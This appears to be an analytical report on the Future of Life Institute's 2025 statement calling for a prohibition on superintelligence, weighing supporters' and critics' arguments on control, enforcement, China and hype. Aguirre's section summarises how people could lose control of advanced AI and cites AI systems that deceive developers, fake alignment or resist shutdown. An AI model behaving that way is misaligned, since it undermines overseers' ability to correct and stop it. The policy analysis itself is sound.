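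An entry on the main website of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) credits the Statement with 134,015 signatures in a copy from 17 June 2026, nearly twice the number on the Statement's own site a month later. The gap is unexplained. The larger number could include signatures that FLI had not finished checking, or names from partner organisations, but both are guesses. FLI was already displaying exactly 134,015 on 12 February, so the figure does not seem to be a live count. The same entry dates the Statement 22 September 2025, a month too early. The lower number is safer to use.

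FLI says it checks all published signatures on its open letters by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review them. It labels signatories "verified" only if it has contacted them directly or they have publicly said they signed. These checks should catch most fake signatures in celebrities' names, but they are much weaker evidence that the 71,390 signatories had thought hard about the two conditions.

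### The argument for safety before development

Russell said the Statement only asks companies to take proper safety precautions, because the people building the technology themselves see "a significant chance" that it will wipe out humanity. In his view, the Statement was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

Russell asks for a burden of proof similar to the one for approving medicines before sale. Few people call it a ban on medicine when a regulator keeps an untested drug off the market, because the manufacturer can end the restriction by producing good evidence. Russell's point about the developers is also hard to answer, because Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction. They can't easily dismiss the danger as an outsider's fantasy, even though that statement gave no probability.

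But drug companies can develop and test a product before they prove it safe, while the Statement would prohibit development itself. Russell's description also leaves out the second condition, which would require even a company with excellent safety measures to wait for the public's agreement. The Center for AI Safety, which was sympathetic, called the demand a "superintelligence moratorium", which seems closer to the text than Russell's description.

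Bengio put more emphasis on what would allow work to continue. He thought frontier systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within a few years and help solve major global problems. To "safely advance toward superintelligence", he wrote, scientists must first work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through wrong goals or misuse. He also wanted the public to have a much stronger say.

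That standard is very hard to meet, since people can misuse almost any capable technology. Bengio's own research suggests how he would try to meet part of it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces the danger to agents, meaning AI systems that plan, act and pursue goals across almost every task people can do. It proposes a "Scientist AI" instead, which would explain the world without acting in it. A system with no goals of its own would have no reason to deceive anyone or resist being switched off. It could still answer a terrorist's question, so misuse would need a separate solution.

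Mowshowitz made a more practical argument, aimed at people who think superintelligence is far away. He read the Statement as forbidding only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. If these sceptics are right, he argued, any reasonable version of the rule would barely affect AI development for years, and if they are wrong, it would start to restrict development when that was needed. The argument works well against someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible. It is less reassuring to a company that expects to build it soon, and FLI itself told TIME that superintelligence could arrive in as little as one to two years.

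### Controllable tools and superintelligence

The Statement's supporters say they are not against AI. Tegmark and Aguirre want controllable tools but not superintelligence, and many signatories make the same distinction. Moore wanted rapid development of "powerful AI tools that help cure diseases". The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and thought tools could deliver AI's benefits more safely.

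Aguirre gives the fullest account of the difference. In *Keep the Future Human*, he breaks AGI down into autonomy (how far a system acts independently), generality (how many kinds of task it can handle) and intelligence (how well it does them). Danger comes from high levels of all three at once. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any biologist is intelligent but narrow. A driverless taxi is autonomous, but only on the road. A chatbot can discuss nearly anything, but a person who reads each answer before using it still makes the decisions.

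A tool in this sense can be extremely capable. Aguirre expects such tools to transform medicine, science and education, and thinks people could combine several of them under human oversight. People combine all three properties, which explains why a machine that did so at a higher level could replace workers instead of helping them. Aguirre answers Altman's and Wu's promises of abundance by arguing that tools could produce the same beneficial technologies without the danger. As with Suleyman's diagnostic system, the evidence is good for particular problems, but nobody has shown that tools could deliver everything the companies expect of superintelligence.

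The distinction is harder to apply than it sounds because a developer can turn a general chatbot into an agent by connecting it to other software and letting it act without approval for each step. The underlying model may stay the same, so a rule that protected tools would have to cover how people use a model as well as how they build it. Companies also have strong reasons to remove human approval, because waiting for it is slow.

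Aguirre went further in a study of control. Three weeks after the Statement, on 13 November 2025, the Future of Life Institute published his *Control Inversion*. He argues there that meaningful control requires people to be able to:

- understand the system
- change its goals
- set limits on its behaviour
- override its decisions
- shut it down in an emergency

He argues that people would lose these abilities because control is partly a contest, and they would be facing a faster and better strategist. He adds that competition would push companies to delegate more and supervise less. As evidence that the contest has begun, he cites existing AI systems that deceive their developers, pretend to share the goals they are trained on, or resist shutdown. These cases show that today's training methods can produce such behaviour, but they don't rule out a future method that would prevent it.

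His most interesting argument applies even to a perfectly loyal system. He imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the speed of everyone else in the company. During the executive's eight-hour day, each employee would do 400 hours of work, or ten ordinary weeks. The executive could read about only a tiny part of this work, and would depend on the staff to choose that part. By the time he objected to a decision, the company would have built months of work on it. He could still give orders, but he would no longer be running the company in any useful sense.

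Aguirre concludes that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it stops giving power to its users, as a tool does, and starts taking power from them. If so, racing to build superintelligence first is self-defeating, because the winner would not control it for long. Meta's plan to give everyone a personal superintelligence would have the same flaw, since each user would be in the slow executive's position. A supporter of the plan could reply that a loyal system would still do what its user wanted. Aguirre treats loyalty as a question of alignment, which he separates from control. His argument doesn't rule out a future in which machines serve people well even though people can't supervise them.

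It does, however, create a difficulty for the Statement, whose first condition requires superintelligence to be controllable. Aguirre considers this level of control "essentially unattainable". If he is right, scientists may never reach the required consensus and the prohibition would be close to permanent. He thinks developers could possibly achieve it by expanding a system's abilities very gradually while mathematically verifying its design, but that would need an almost complete reversal of current practice. Asked on the podcast Clearer Thinking whether a safe superintelligent AI was possible, he answered, "I hope so, but I fear maybe not." Bengio writes as though the conditions are a research programme that might succeed. Both men can sign the Statement because it doesn't require them to agree on whether the prohibition will ever end.

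### The argument for stopping everyone at once

The Statement is also meant to keep cautious companies from losing to less cautious ones, a problem that Suleyman raised and left open. Tegmark said he empathised with the chief executives because they were stuck in a "race to the bottom". A prohibition covering all of them would let each stop without giving a rival the lead. Tegmark wanted to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government stepped in.

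The prohibition would work only if it reached beyond the United States. The technology critic Tristan Harris, another signatory, argued that neither the US nor China "wins" by building something much smarter than itself that it can't control. He cited an understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi to keep AI out of nuclear command and control as a precedent for cooperation. It shows that the two governments can agree on a limit when both see the same danger. But that limit was much easier to accept, because neither country's economic plans depended on giving AI control of nuclear weapons.

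Harris's argument also depends on both governments believing that control would fail. A government that expected to control superintelligence would still have an enormous incentive to build it first. Aguirre's work on control is therefore more important to the campaign than its absence from the Statement suggests. If he could persuade the governments that the winner would gain nothing, they would have much less reason to race.

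### How it differs from the pause letter and the red lines call

Well-known people had also signed FLI's 2023 pause letter. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures at the letter's launch, and the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* gives a later total of 31,810. Musk, the most prominent signatory, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time.

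A month before the Statement, the Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced another appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, at the United Nations General Assembly. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, all nonprofits, had organised it. More than 200 politicians and scientists signed at first, including ten Nobel Prize winners. Bengio, Hinton, Harari and Fry supported both this call and the Statement.

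| | Pause letter (March 2023) | Red lines call (September 2025) | Statement (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should act | AI laboratories, or governments if they refuse | Governments, through an international agreement | Not specified |
| What should stop | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Unacceptable uses and behaviours, for governments to define | Developing superintelligence |
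| When | Immediately | Agreement by the end of 2026 | No date |
| For how long | At least six months | No end date | At least until both conditions hold |

The pause letter would have interrupted work on the companies' next products, and it was clear within weeks that they had ignored it. The Statement would not restrict ordinary AI products and sets no deadline. This attracted some people who had rejected the earlier letter. Mowshowitz had refused to sign in 2023 because he thought that letter deeply flawed, and he complained that opponents had since used it to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI. He placed the Statement between the pause letter and the extinction statement, since it goes further than calling the risk a priority but does not call for an immediate pause.

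The red lines call would prohibit different things from the Statement. Its organisers did not choose the lines themselves, but their suggestions included AI systems that copy themselves without permission, the design of biological weapons, and mass surveillance. A model far below superintelligence could cross any of these lines, for example by helping someone design a pathogen, without breaching the Statement's prohibition. A superintelligence would breach that prohibition even if it had never harmed anyone and had crossed none of the suggested red lines. The two appeals therefore complement each other, which helps to explain why the same people signed both.

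The red lines call also asks for strong enforcement by an independent organisation, which the Statement does not specify. These demands made the call easier for a government to reject. Days after it was announced, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology policy director, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". He was objecting to control by international bodies, which did not rule out the American prohibition that Tegmark hoped for.

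## The case against a prohibition

Opponents of the Statement object for different reasons. Officials in the Trump administration, and investors who want AI to advance quickly, oppose slowing down. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had recently worked in the White House, takes superintelligence seriously and expects AI to need rules, but he thinks a prohibition could make things worse.

### Opponents who reject slowing down

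David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made his case before the Statement appeared. According to Fortune (2025), he wrote in August 2025 that the leading models were "clustering around similar performance benchmarks" and that companies kept overtaking one another. He concluded that no godlike superintelligence was pulling ahead of the rest, and that competition between five American companies would help the country win the AI race. His argument offers some reassurance to anyone who fears that one laboratory will dominate, but it does little to address FLI's main worry, because five competing companies could each build a system they can't control.

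Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House policy adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter, according to Mowshowitz, posting as thezvi. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025) reported that Krishnan had told a conference a month earlier that the AI race comes down to market share. He wanted the world to use American chips and models, so any delay would look like a loss. But he had also said he didn't expect even AGI soon, so the "Stop AI" label makes sense only if a prohibition would spread to ordinary models, which Ball also worried about.

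Other officials had dismissed the underlying fear in the weeks before the launch. Transformer, whose publisher receives donations from FLI, noted that Kratsios had played down AI's "existential risk" and that Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that in November Sacks blamed public hostility to AI on a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex". By January he was warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race, according to *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (Bove, 2026).

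FLI did launch an $8 million advertising campaign in five states in early 2026, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. But a well-funded claim can still be true, and Sacks's complaint is not evidence about whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

The administration had not softened its position a year later. In September 2026, *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) reported that Trump had attacked Amodei and other executives who wanted regulation. By then he was arguing with the heads of AI companies as well as campaigners.

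Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, also opposes a ban but would accept more oversight. In a December 2025 summary of his argument, ITIF (2025) describes ban proposals as resting "on speculation, not evidence" and today's AI systems as "powerful tools, not autonomous threats". He would have the government monitor incidents and audit high-risk systems. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill in September 2026, ITIF (2026) repeated the objection and added that better AI could lower costs for American families.

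Castro is right that nobody has direct evidence about superintelligence, because nobody has built one. For the same reason, the good record of today's tools can't show that it would be safe. His preferred measures find faults in systems that already exist, so they work only if the first serious failure is small enough to survive.

### Why Ball objects

Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, helped draft America's AI Action Plan, the main document of federal AI strategy. In an interview recorded a month before the Statement with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he treated superintelligence as something that might come soon but considered most proposals for governing it premature. He set out his objections at length in a podcast debate with Tegmark, which Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025) dates to 21 November.

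Tegmark and Ball gave vastly different estimates of the danger when Shapira, the host of *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, asked each for a probability. Ball put the chance of AI taking control and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of people losing control at more than 90% if governments imposed nothing like the approval process for medicines. Shapira believes their policies simply follow from these estimates. The estimates do explain much of the dispute, but someone who thought the risk was 10% would still need answers to several of Ball's objections.

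### Who would judge the two conditions

FLI did not say who would decide whether scientists had reached consensus or the public had agreed. Ball illustrated the problem with GPT-7, an imaginary future model that is very useful but displaces some workers. If a law required the nine justices of the US Supreme Court to vote on whether GPT-7 was likely to take over the world, he wouldn't support the law, but he wouldn't worry much about the result, because he expected all nine to vote no. In his second example, a panel that included union representatives and considered whether the model might displace workers could block it.

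Tegmark agreed that this could happen. He had talked to many of the first signatories and found that their reasons varied. Mullen saw loss of control as a national security threat, while Bannon feared that workers would end up dependent on handouts. Some religious leaders objected to technologists building what sounded like a new god. Even if scientists completely solved the control problem, Bannon would still have his reason to withhold consent.

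Tegmark's remedy was to start with one light requirement. Before launching a system, a company would have to make a good quantitative case that the system would not overthrow the US government. The judges would have a much clearer question to answer, but the requirement would leave out public buy-in, one of the Statement's two conditions.

A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the two conditions. It's a good question, because people have often panicked about inventions they later valued. Tegmark answers that societies could learn from their mistakes with fire and cars, adding fire codes and seat belts after people had died. He argues that one mistake is too many with hydrogen bombs, and he puts superintelligence in the same category. Ball accepts that lawsuits can't deal with the worst disasters, since the damages could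 exceed everything a company owns, but he doubts that superintelligence will cause such a disaster.

### Where the line would fall

A prohibition would also have to distinguish powerful tools from forbidden systems. Ball expected that by about 2030 a system would have largely solved mathematics, would make a century of progress in some sciences within a decade, and would write code and reason about law better than anyone. He asked how such a system could not count as superintelligent, but saw nothing inherently dangerous in it. He thought a legislature that tried to ban superintelligence would ban this system too.

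*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's bill announced in 2026, gives him some support. Its definition includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which is closer to the usual meaning of AGI and much wider than FLI's definition.

Tegmark replied that a law need not define superintelligence. It could name the harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons, and require companies to show that their systems won't cause them. He compared this to nuclear power. As he described it, a company can choose its own reactor design, but to get permission to build, it must calculate that a meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

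Ball didn't think the comparison worked. Aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for positive claims about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, not for proof that the plane will never crash. A general-purpose AI model has no obvious list of parts for an inspector to check, and it can do far more things than a plane. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails because they have watched many valves fail, but they have no such record for superintelligence.

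Tegmark and three students calculated how often people would lose control if they used weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. In their most optimistic scenario, this method failed 92% of the time. That is a reason to be cautious about the method, but a regulator would need to trust the calculation's assumptions before using the result to approve or reject a real system.

Tegmark's proposal is therefore specific enough for legislators to write into law, but it leaves the hardest technical judgement to the licensing body. Ball noticed that it also differs from the policy in the Statement. He said at the end that Tegmark had not spent much time defending the Statement itself, and the transcript supports this.

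### Enforcement and the concentration of power

Ball's earliest objection was about who would do the research needed to lift the ban. In October he asked on X how anyone could prove a superintelligence safe without building it, as Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* recounts. If nobody could, some organisation would need permission to build one while everyone else obeyed the ban. Ball expected governments, which already have armies and police, to control this "sanctioned venue and institution", and he called the arrangement "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

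In the debate he said he feared a society in which a small group would control AI as a tool of violence, a middle class would live off legal privileges, and a large underclass would have little practical power. He thought licensing could make such a society more likely, and he feared that outcome more than losing the race to China.

Ball said he objected to the "until proven safe" part and would have kept quiet if FLI had written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed that FLI added the conditions to win over people like Ball. But Ball's position is consistent, because only a ban that ends when scientists are satisfied needs an official builder to produce the evidence.

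How much power a prohibition would give to whoever does the research depends on whether scientists can learn enough from weaker systems. Ball thinks they would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence. A participant in the same exchange, whom Mowshowitz identifies only as Simeon, replied that governments ban unsafe technologies without centralising power and that developers can prove safety before building. If Simeon is right, many laboratories could do the research and no monopoly would follow. Mowshowitz agreed with Simeon's conclusion more than with his claim about proof, so this part of Ball's objection remains unanswered.

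Enforcing the ban is a separate problem. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who want a treaty against superintelligence, accept that governments would have to monitor compliance and enforce it strictly (*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). They cite nuclear, biological and chemical weapons agreements as precedents. Weapons inspectors can look for particular materials and equipment, but much AI work looks the same whether or not it is harmless. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) argues for a treaty but acknowledges this difficulty.

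The best reply is that enforcers could track computing power, as Aguirre proposed, instead of watching everyone with a computer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting the scale of training while letting people keep using current, safe AI. But it would also restrict dangerous research, which inspectors can't detect by counting chips. The more a dangerous system depends on clever methods instead of computing power, the more intrusive the monitoring would have to be.

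Ball has shown that a prohibition could produce a dangerous monopoly, but he still needs to show that it is more likely to do so than an unrestricted race between a few companies. Such a race could also concentrate power. Tegmark said some critics feared an unprecedented transfer of power to a small group in San Francisco.

### The argument about China

Many opponents also believe that an American ban would give China the lead. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* summarises an article that called a ban "unilateral disarmament" and argued that the United States could no more outlaw computational reasoning than it could outlaw mathematics. Ball thought America would do itself great harm by slowing down while others carried on, and he doubted that governments would agree on an international ban.

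The argument works well against a ban that applies only to Americans, and some campaigners for prohibition agree. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, also calls a ban on new data centres in one country "unilateral disarmament" in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* It adds that even stopping American companies everywhere would not be enough, because Alibaba and others could continue. FLI's text is not limited to one country, so the objection to it is that a worldwide ban is unattainable.

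Tegmark thinks China would stop for its own reasons. He distinguished a race for economic and military dominance, which a country can win with controllable tools, from a race to release something nobody can control, which he called a "suicide race". He expected the Chinese Communist Party to forbid anything that might overthrow it. As evidence, he cited Musk, who said he had warned senior Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence would end up running China. According to Tegmark, China introduced its first AI regulations within a month.

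This account is second-hand, and the timing doesn't show that Musk's warning caused the rules. Wu's public commitment to superintelligence at Alibaba also counts against Tegmark's optimism. Beijing might still step in if Alibaba came close, but an American president would be taking a large risk by relying on that. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, led jointly by the United States and China, deals with the problem more directly, but it requires the cooperation that Ball doubts.

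### Mowshowitz's defence of a vague statement

Ball complained that signatories could feel good about the Statement without accepting the drawbacks of any policy that would put it into effect. Any workable version, he said, "would not feel nice to sign". Mowshowitz replied that few people would want to sign a statement in favour of the alternative either. Unless governments coordinate, he argued, somebody will build a superintelligence soon after it becomes possible.

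He then objected that Ball and Krishnan were offering only two options, building superintelligence as soon as possible or creating a world body with unchecked power. He believed there were others, and argued that people would struggle to find them if nobody could reject the first without endorsing the second. In the same exchange, the blogger Scott Alexander said he thought people could declare a shared aim and work out the plans afterwards, and asked why even the version Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Ball accepted that campaigners against slavery had declared their aim before working out their plans.

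Mowshowitz reads the signatories as agreeing that building superintelligence under anything like present conditions would be a terrible idea. Like Tegmark's comparison with child labour, this reading is a good answer to anyone who calls the Statement empty because it isn't a draft law.

Mowshowitz's defence doesn't answer Ball's objection about implementation, and he mostly concedes it. Whether a prohibition is better than nothing depends on who enforces it and where they draw the line, so a signatory can't know in advance whether she will like the result. FLI also chose the word "prohibition", which commits signatories to more than a judgement about present conditions.

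In the debate, Tegmark conceded the vagueness, calling it "not a bug, but a feature". He also described FLI's aim as getting "some kind of restrictions" on the race, which is much weaker than the prohibition the statement calls for.

The March 2026 declaration made somewhat more specific demands. TAG24 reports that its 34 principles include mandatory labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. The declaration's supporters, including Bannon, Bengio and Russell, have therefore committed themselves to more than they did in October. But a regulator could not use either measure to determine which models are too powerful to train.

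### What a regulator would do about GPT-7

Suppose OpenAI tells a regulator that it is about to train GPT-7. The company expects the model to outperform every lawyer and programmer, and it can't rule out that the model will surpass people at almost everything else.

The Statement would require a regulator to stop OpenAI from training GPT-7 if the result would be a superintelligence, but nobody could be sure of that before training. Mowshowitz's version would let the regulator step in if there were a substantial chance of superintelligence, and OpenAI could go ahead only after making a strong case that this was wise. Scher and colleagues would avoid the need for a prediction by limiting the size of training runs, so a large enough GPT-7 would be stopped even if it would have been harmless.

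Tegmark would ask OpenAI to submit a safety case to independent experts with no money at stake. If the company couldn't show that it would keep control of its system, the experts would reject the application and invite it to try again. In the debate he usually spoke of approval before launch, but a system could escape control inside the laboratory before then, so the Statement is right to cover development. His nuclear example fits the Statement better, because the company in it needs permission before it starts building.

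Sacks and Krishnan have given the regulator no reason to intervene. Castro would have the regulator audit GPT-7 if it posed a high risk, and track incidents. Ball would let OpenAI train the model and rely on the courts if it caused harm. He would also put controls on the later steps needed to cause a disaster. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA would screen orders, so that a terrorist who got a virus design from GPT-7 would have trouble producing it.

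Ball also trusted the large AI companies to hold back a model that looked capable of overthrowing the government, and to call the government themselves. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects, wouldn't have sold it had they known. He wrongly claimed that the drug had more than 100,000 American victims. The true history supports his argument better, since the FDA had not approved the drug and very few of the roughly 10,000 babies it harmed worldwide were in the United States.

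Ball said he might support asking laboratories for guarantees about how they test their models, depending on the details. OpenAI can run those tests only on a model it has at least partly trained, and by then the development that FLI wants to prohibit would be well under way.

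## The case that the word is marketing, whoever uses it

Ball and Tegmark disagree about how to govern a superintelligence, but both think somebody might build one. Other critics reject that assumption. They argue that companies talk about superintelligence because it attracts money, and that campaigners who warn about it end up advertising the companies' products.

The complaint predates the companies' announcements. O'Shaughnessy (2023) made it to policymakers in September 2023 in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*.

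### Whether the word refers to anything

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna object to the idea of intelligence behind the word in *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, an extract from *The AI Con*, their 2025 book about hype. They argue that talk of superintelligence treats intelligence as a measurable quantity by which people and machines can be ranked, and that racists have long used that idea to justify inequality.

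Bender and Hanna give an example from 2023, when Microsoft researchers claimed that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. An early version of the paper took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 newspaper editorial defending *The Bell Curve*, a book that attributed differences between racial groups mostly to genes. The researchers removed the definition after Bender and Hanna told them where it came from.

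This history is a good reason to distrust any single scale of intelligence, but Bostrom's definition doesn't need one. If a machine greatly outperformed every specialist at nearly every task, nobody would need a combined score to see that it was ahead. A common scale becomes necessary when a machine is far ahead at some tasks and behind at others, as today's systems are.

*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), published on 3 June, four weeks before Zuckerberg's memo, calls AGI a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. Hanna and Bender think the industry uses the term to inspire awe, as it used "AI" until marketing made that word lose its effect. By their reasoning, "superintelligence" looks like the next replacement and should lose its effect too. In July 2026, Altman said he was thinking about what comes after superintelligence. That fits the prediction,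 but it also fits the simpler explanation that he thought OpenAI was getting close to superintelligence.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call superintelligence a "slippery" concept and replace it with two others, capability (what a system can do) and power (its ability to change its surroundings). They accept that capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power with ordinary engineering methods such as audits, restricted access and automatic cut-offs.

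In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe superintelligence as "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". Much depends on whom AI is compared with. Comparing it with a person without tools is odd, since people owe most of their power to technology. It is fairer to compare it with a person using AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than that person.

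They make an exception for games such as chess, where machines are so fast that a human partner can do little better than accept their moves. They believe speed matters this much in very few real jobs. Aguirre's example of a slow chief executive directly challenges that belief, because the executive loses control of his company only through being slow. If more work turns out to resemble chess, a person using AI will still be nominally in charge but will contribute very little.

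Unlike most people in this argument, Narayanan and Kapoor make testable predictions. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They criticise an earlier persuasion experiment, in which a model tried to talk people into giving a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity willingly. So an AI system could beat professional fundraisers without disproving the second prediction.

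### Whether warnings work as advertising

Bender and Hanna ask why so many people warn about an existential risk from superintelligence while spending so much money on building it. They answer that claims about conscious machines help to sell AI, and that the hype draws on films in which a superintelligence fights humanity. Warning that a product might destroy the world also implies that it is powerful.

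They extended the criticism to campaigners in Bender and Hanna (2026), *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, a May podcast episode about a panel that Sanders had held with Tegmark and other researchers. Their guest Nathalie Maréchal, a policy researcher at Northeastern University, called superintelligence "made up", and Bender said she thought it would never happen. Maréchal objected to comparisons with nuclear weapons, because those exist and everyone understands that humans control them. She argued that talk of a future being with its own goals hides the people who build, sell and profit from AI.

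A December 2025 essay in *Noema* magazine made a similar complaint. It argued that the future of AI belongs to the public, not to "those who warn most loudly of gods or monsters", according to Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*.

The claim that campaigners do the companies' advertising could be about their motives or about the effect of what they say. The evidence on motives is weak. FLI sells no AI, and it received its largest donation, cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, in 2021, four years before the Statement. Bender said that following the money would show that neither side represents most people. Maréchal pointed to the large sums that effective altruists, whose philanthropic movement funds much of the work on AI risk, were putting into elections and think tanks. This spending shows that the campaigners have rich supporters, but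 not that those supporters expect a profit.

The claim about effects is more plausible. The Statement is a good example because it relies on the companies' own account of their goal. In FLI's launch press release, Hardin quotes Aguirre saying that companies are "racing toward smarter-than-human AI". If the companies' executives are exaggerating, FLI has repeated the exaggeration and added the authority of Nobel laureates.

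Still, the Statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, which would be a strange way to market it. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei are not among the Statement's prominent signatories, and they would have had more reason to sign if they had thought its warning was good publicity. Sacks blames such warnings for turning the public against AI. That is also hard to reconcile with the claim that they help sell it, unless the same warning frightens voters and impresses investors.

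Maréchal's point about responsibility applies more to some campaign speeches than to the Statement, because a prohibition on development would restrict the people who build AI. Hanna also objected that Tegmark seems content with the industry as long as it gives up superintelligence, however much power it has already gathered, and the Statement indeed does nothing to limit that power.

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres make the broadest version of the argument. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism to longtermism, that they think inspired the pursuit of AGI. They argue that these ideas descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and that people building AGI use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which introduces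 their paper, complains about companies "throwing money" at AGI and mocks the $7 trillion that Altman reportedly wanted.

Their stated target is AGI, although their objection to building an all-knowing system would apply even more strongly to superintelligence. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* criticizes the acronym, asking whether the label "actually tell[s] us anything", which is roughly what Bender and Hanna ask about AGI. The many people the label covers disagree about a great deal, including whether to build superintelligence at all.

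Gebru and Torres want researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. FLI's call for controllable tools is similar, so the critics and the campaigners want companies to build much the same things, though for almost opposite reasons.

### Money and hiring

UW Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) quotes Bender as telling *National Geographic*, "What companies mean when they say AI is 'venture capitalists, please give us money'". The claim behind the joke can be partly checked against what companies raised and spent.

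Meta spent heavily as it set up its new laboratory. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Wang's company, Scale AI. Altman said that month that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive replied that only a few very senior jobs came with terms like those. Meta's capital spending, most of it on data centres and their computers, rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025.

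The word can't explain most of that increase. In January 2025, five months before he named the laboratory, Zuckerberg announced plans to spend $60 billion to $65 billion. By the end of April the forecast was $64 billion to $72 billion, a range that already included the final figure. Meta also had a simpler reason to invest. It earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, and better models help it choose and produce adverts.

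The word may have mattered more for recruitment. A researcher with several offers might prefer a laboratory with a grand purpose, and Zuckerberg's memo was partly a recruitment pitch. But candidates were also offered extraordinary pay and a great deal of computing power, so outsiders cannot tell how much the name added. At least two recruits went back to OpenAI within weeks.

Meta also placed its existing AI teams under the name, so it covered much more than a search for superintelligence. On 22 October 2025, the day FLI published the Statement, Meta announced about 600 job cuts in the organisation but spared the new group that was building its next models. In early 2026 Transformer reported that Meta's next model was late and reportedly worse than the best from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For at least the laboratory's first eight months, then, "superintelligence" described its goal more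 than what it had built.

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, is the best evidence that the word can attract investment. Investors valued it at $5 billion in September 2024 and $32 billion in April 2025, although it had no product and said it would release nothing before a safe superintelligence. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* calls claims about AGI "central to their sales pitch for investment" and cites the company's valuation.

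However, investors were also drawn by Sutskever's record as one of the most successful researchers in the field. A rough comparison is Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. It raised $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. It had no product either, and Murati had not promised superintelligence. Her investors were evidently willing to pay billions for a famous founder and a team of well-known researchers. The word may have helped Sutskever's company reach its higher valuation, but his reputation could explain the difference just as well.

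Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, connected the word to money most openly. At the White House on 21 January 2025, he helped announce Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American AI infrastructure. Hanna and Bender quote him saying that AGI was coming very soon but was "not the goal", because artificial superintelligence would follow. They argue that such promises help motivate projects like Stargate. Son probably believed what he said, since he was committing SoftBank's own money, but SoftBank also borrows and has to persuade its lenders.

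Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, recognised the pattern from nuclear fusion, which he has long supported. Its promoters have also offered a utopia that is "just one round of investment away". Yet fusion is real, and engineers may still build a working power station despite decades of overselling. Overselling superintelligence would likewise be a reason to doubt the predicted dates and the claims made to investors, but it would not show that the goal is empty.

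For Meta and Safe Superintelligence, the public evidence is mostly that they used the word while raising or spending large sums. Showing that the word caused any of this would require investors' records or testimony from recruits who turned down similar offers elsewhere.

### The contract that gave "AGI" a price

The term "AGI" had consequences that "superintelligence" did not, because OpenAI and Microsoft had written it into their contract. Microsoft funded OpenAI from 2019 in return for rights to use its technology, but according to OpenAI's public description of its structure, those rights did not cover AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

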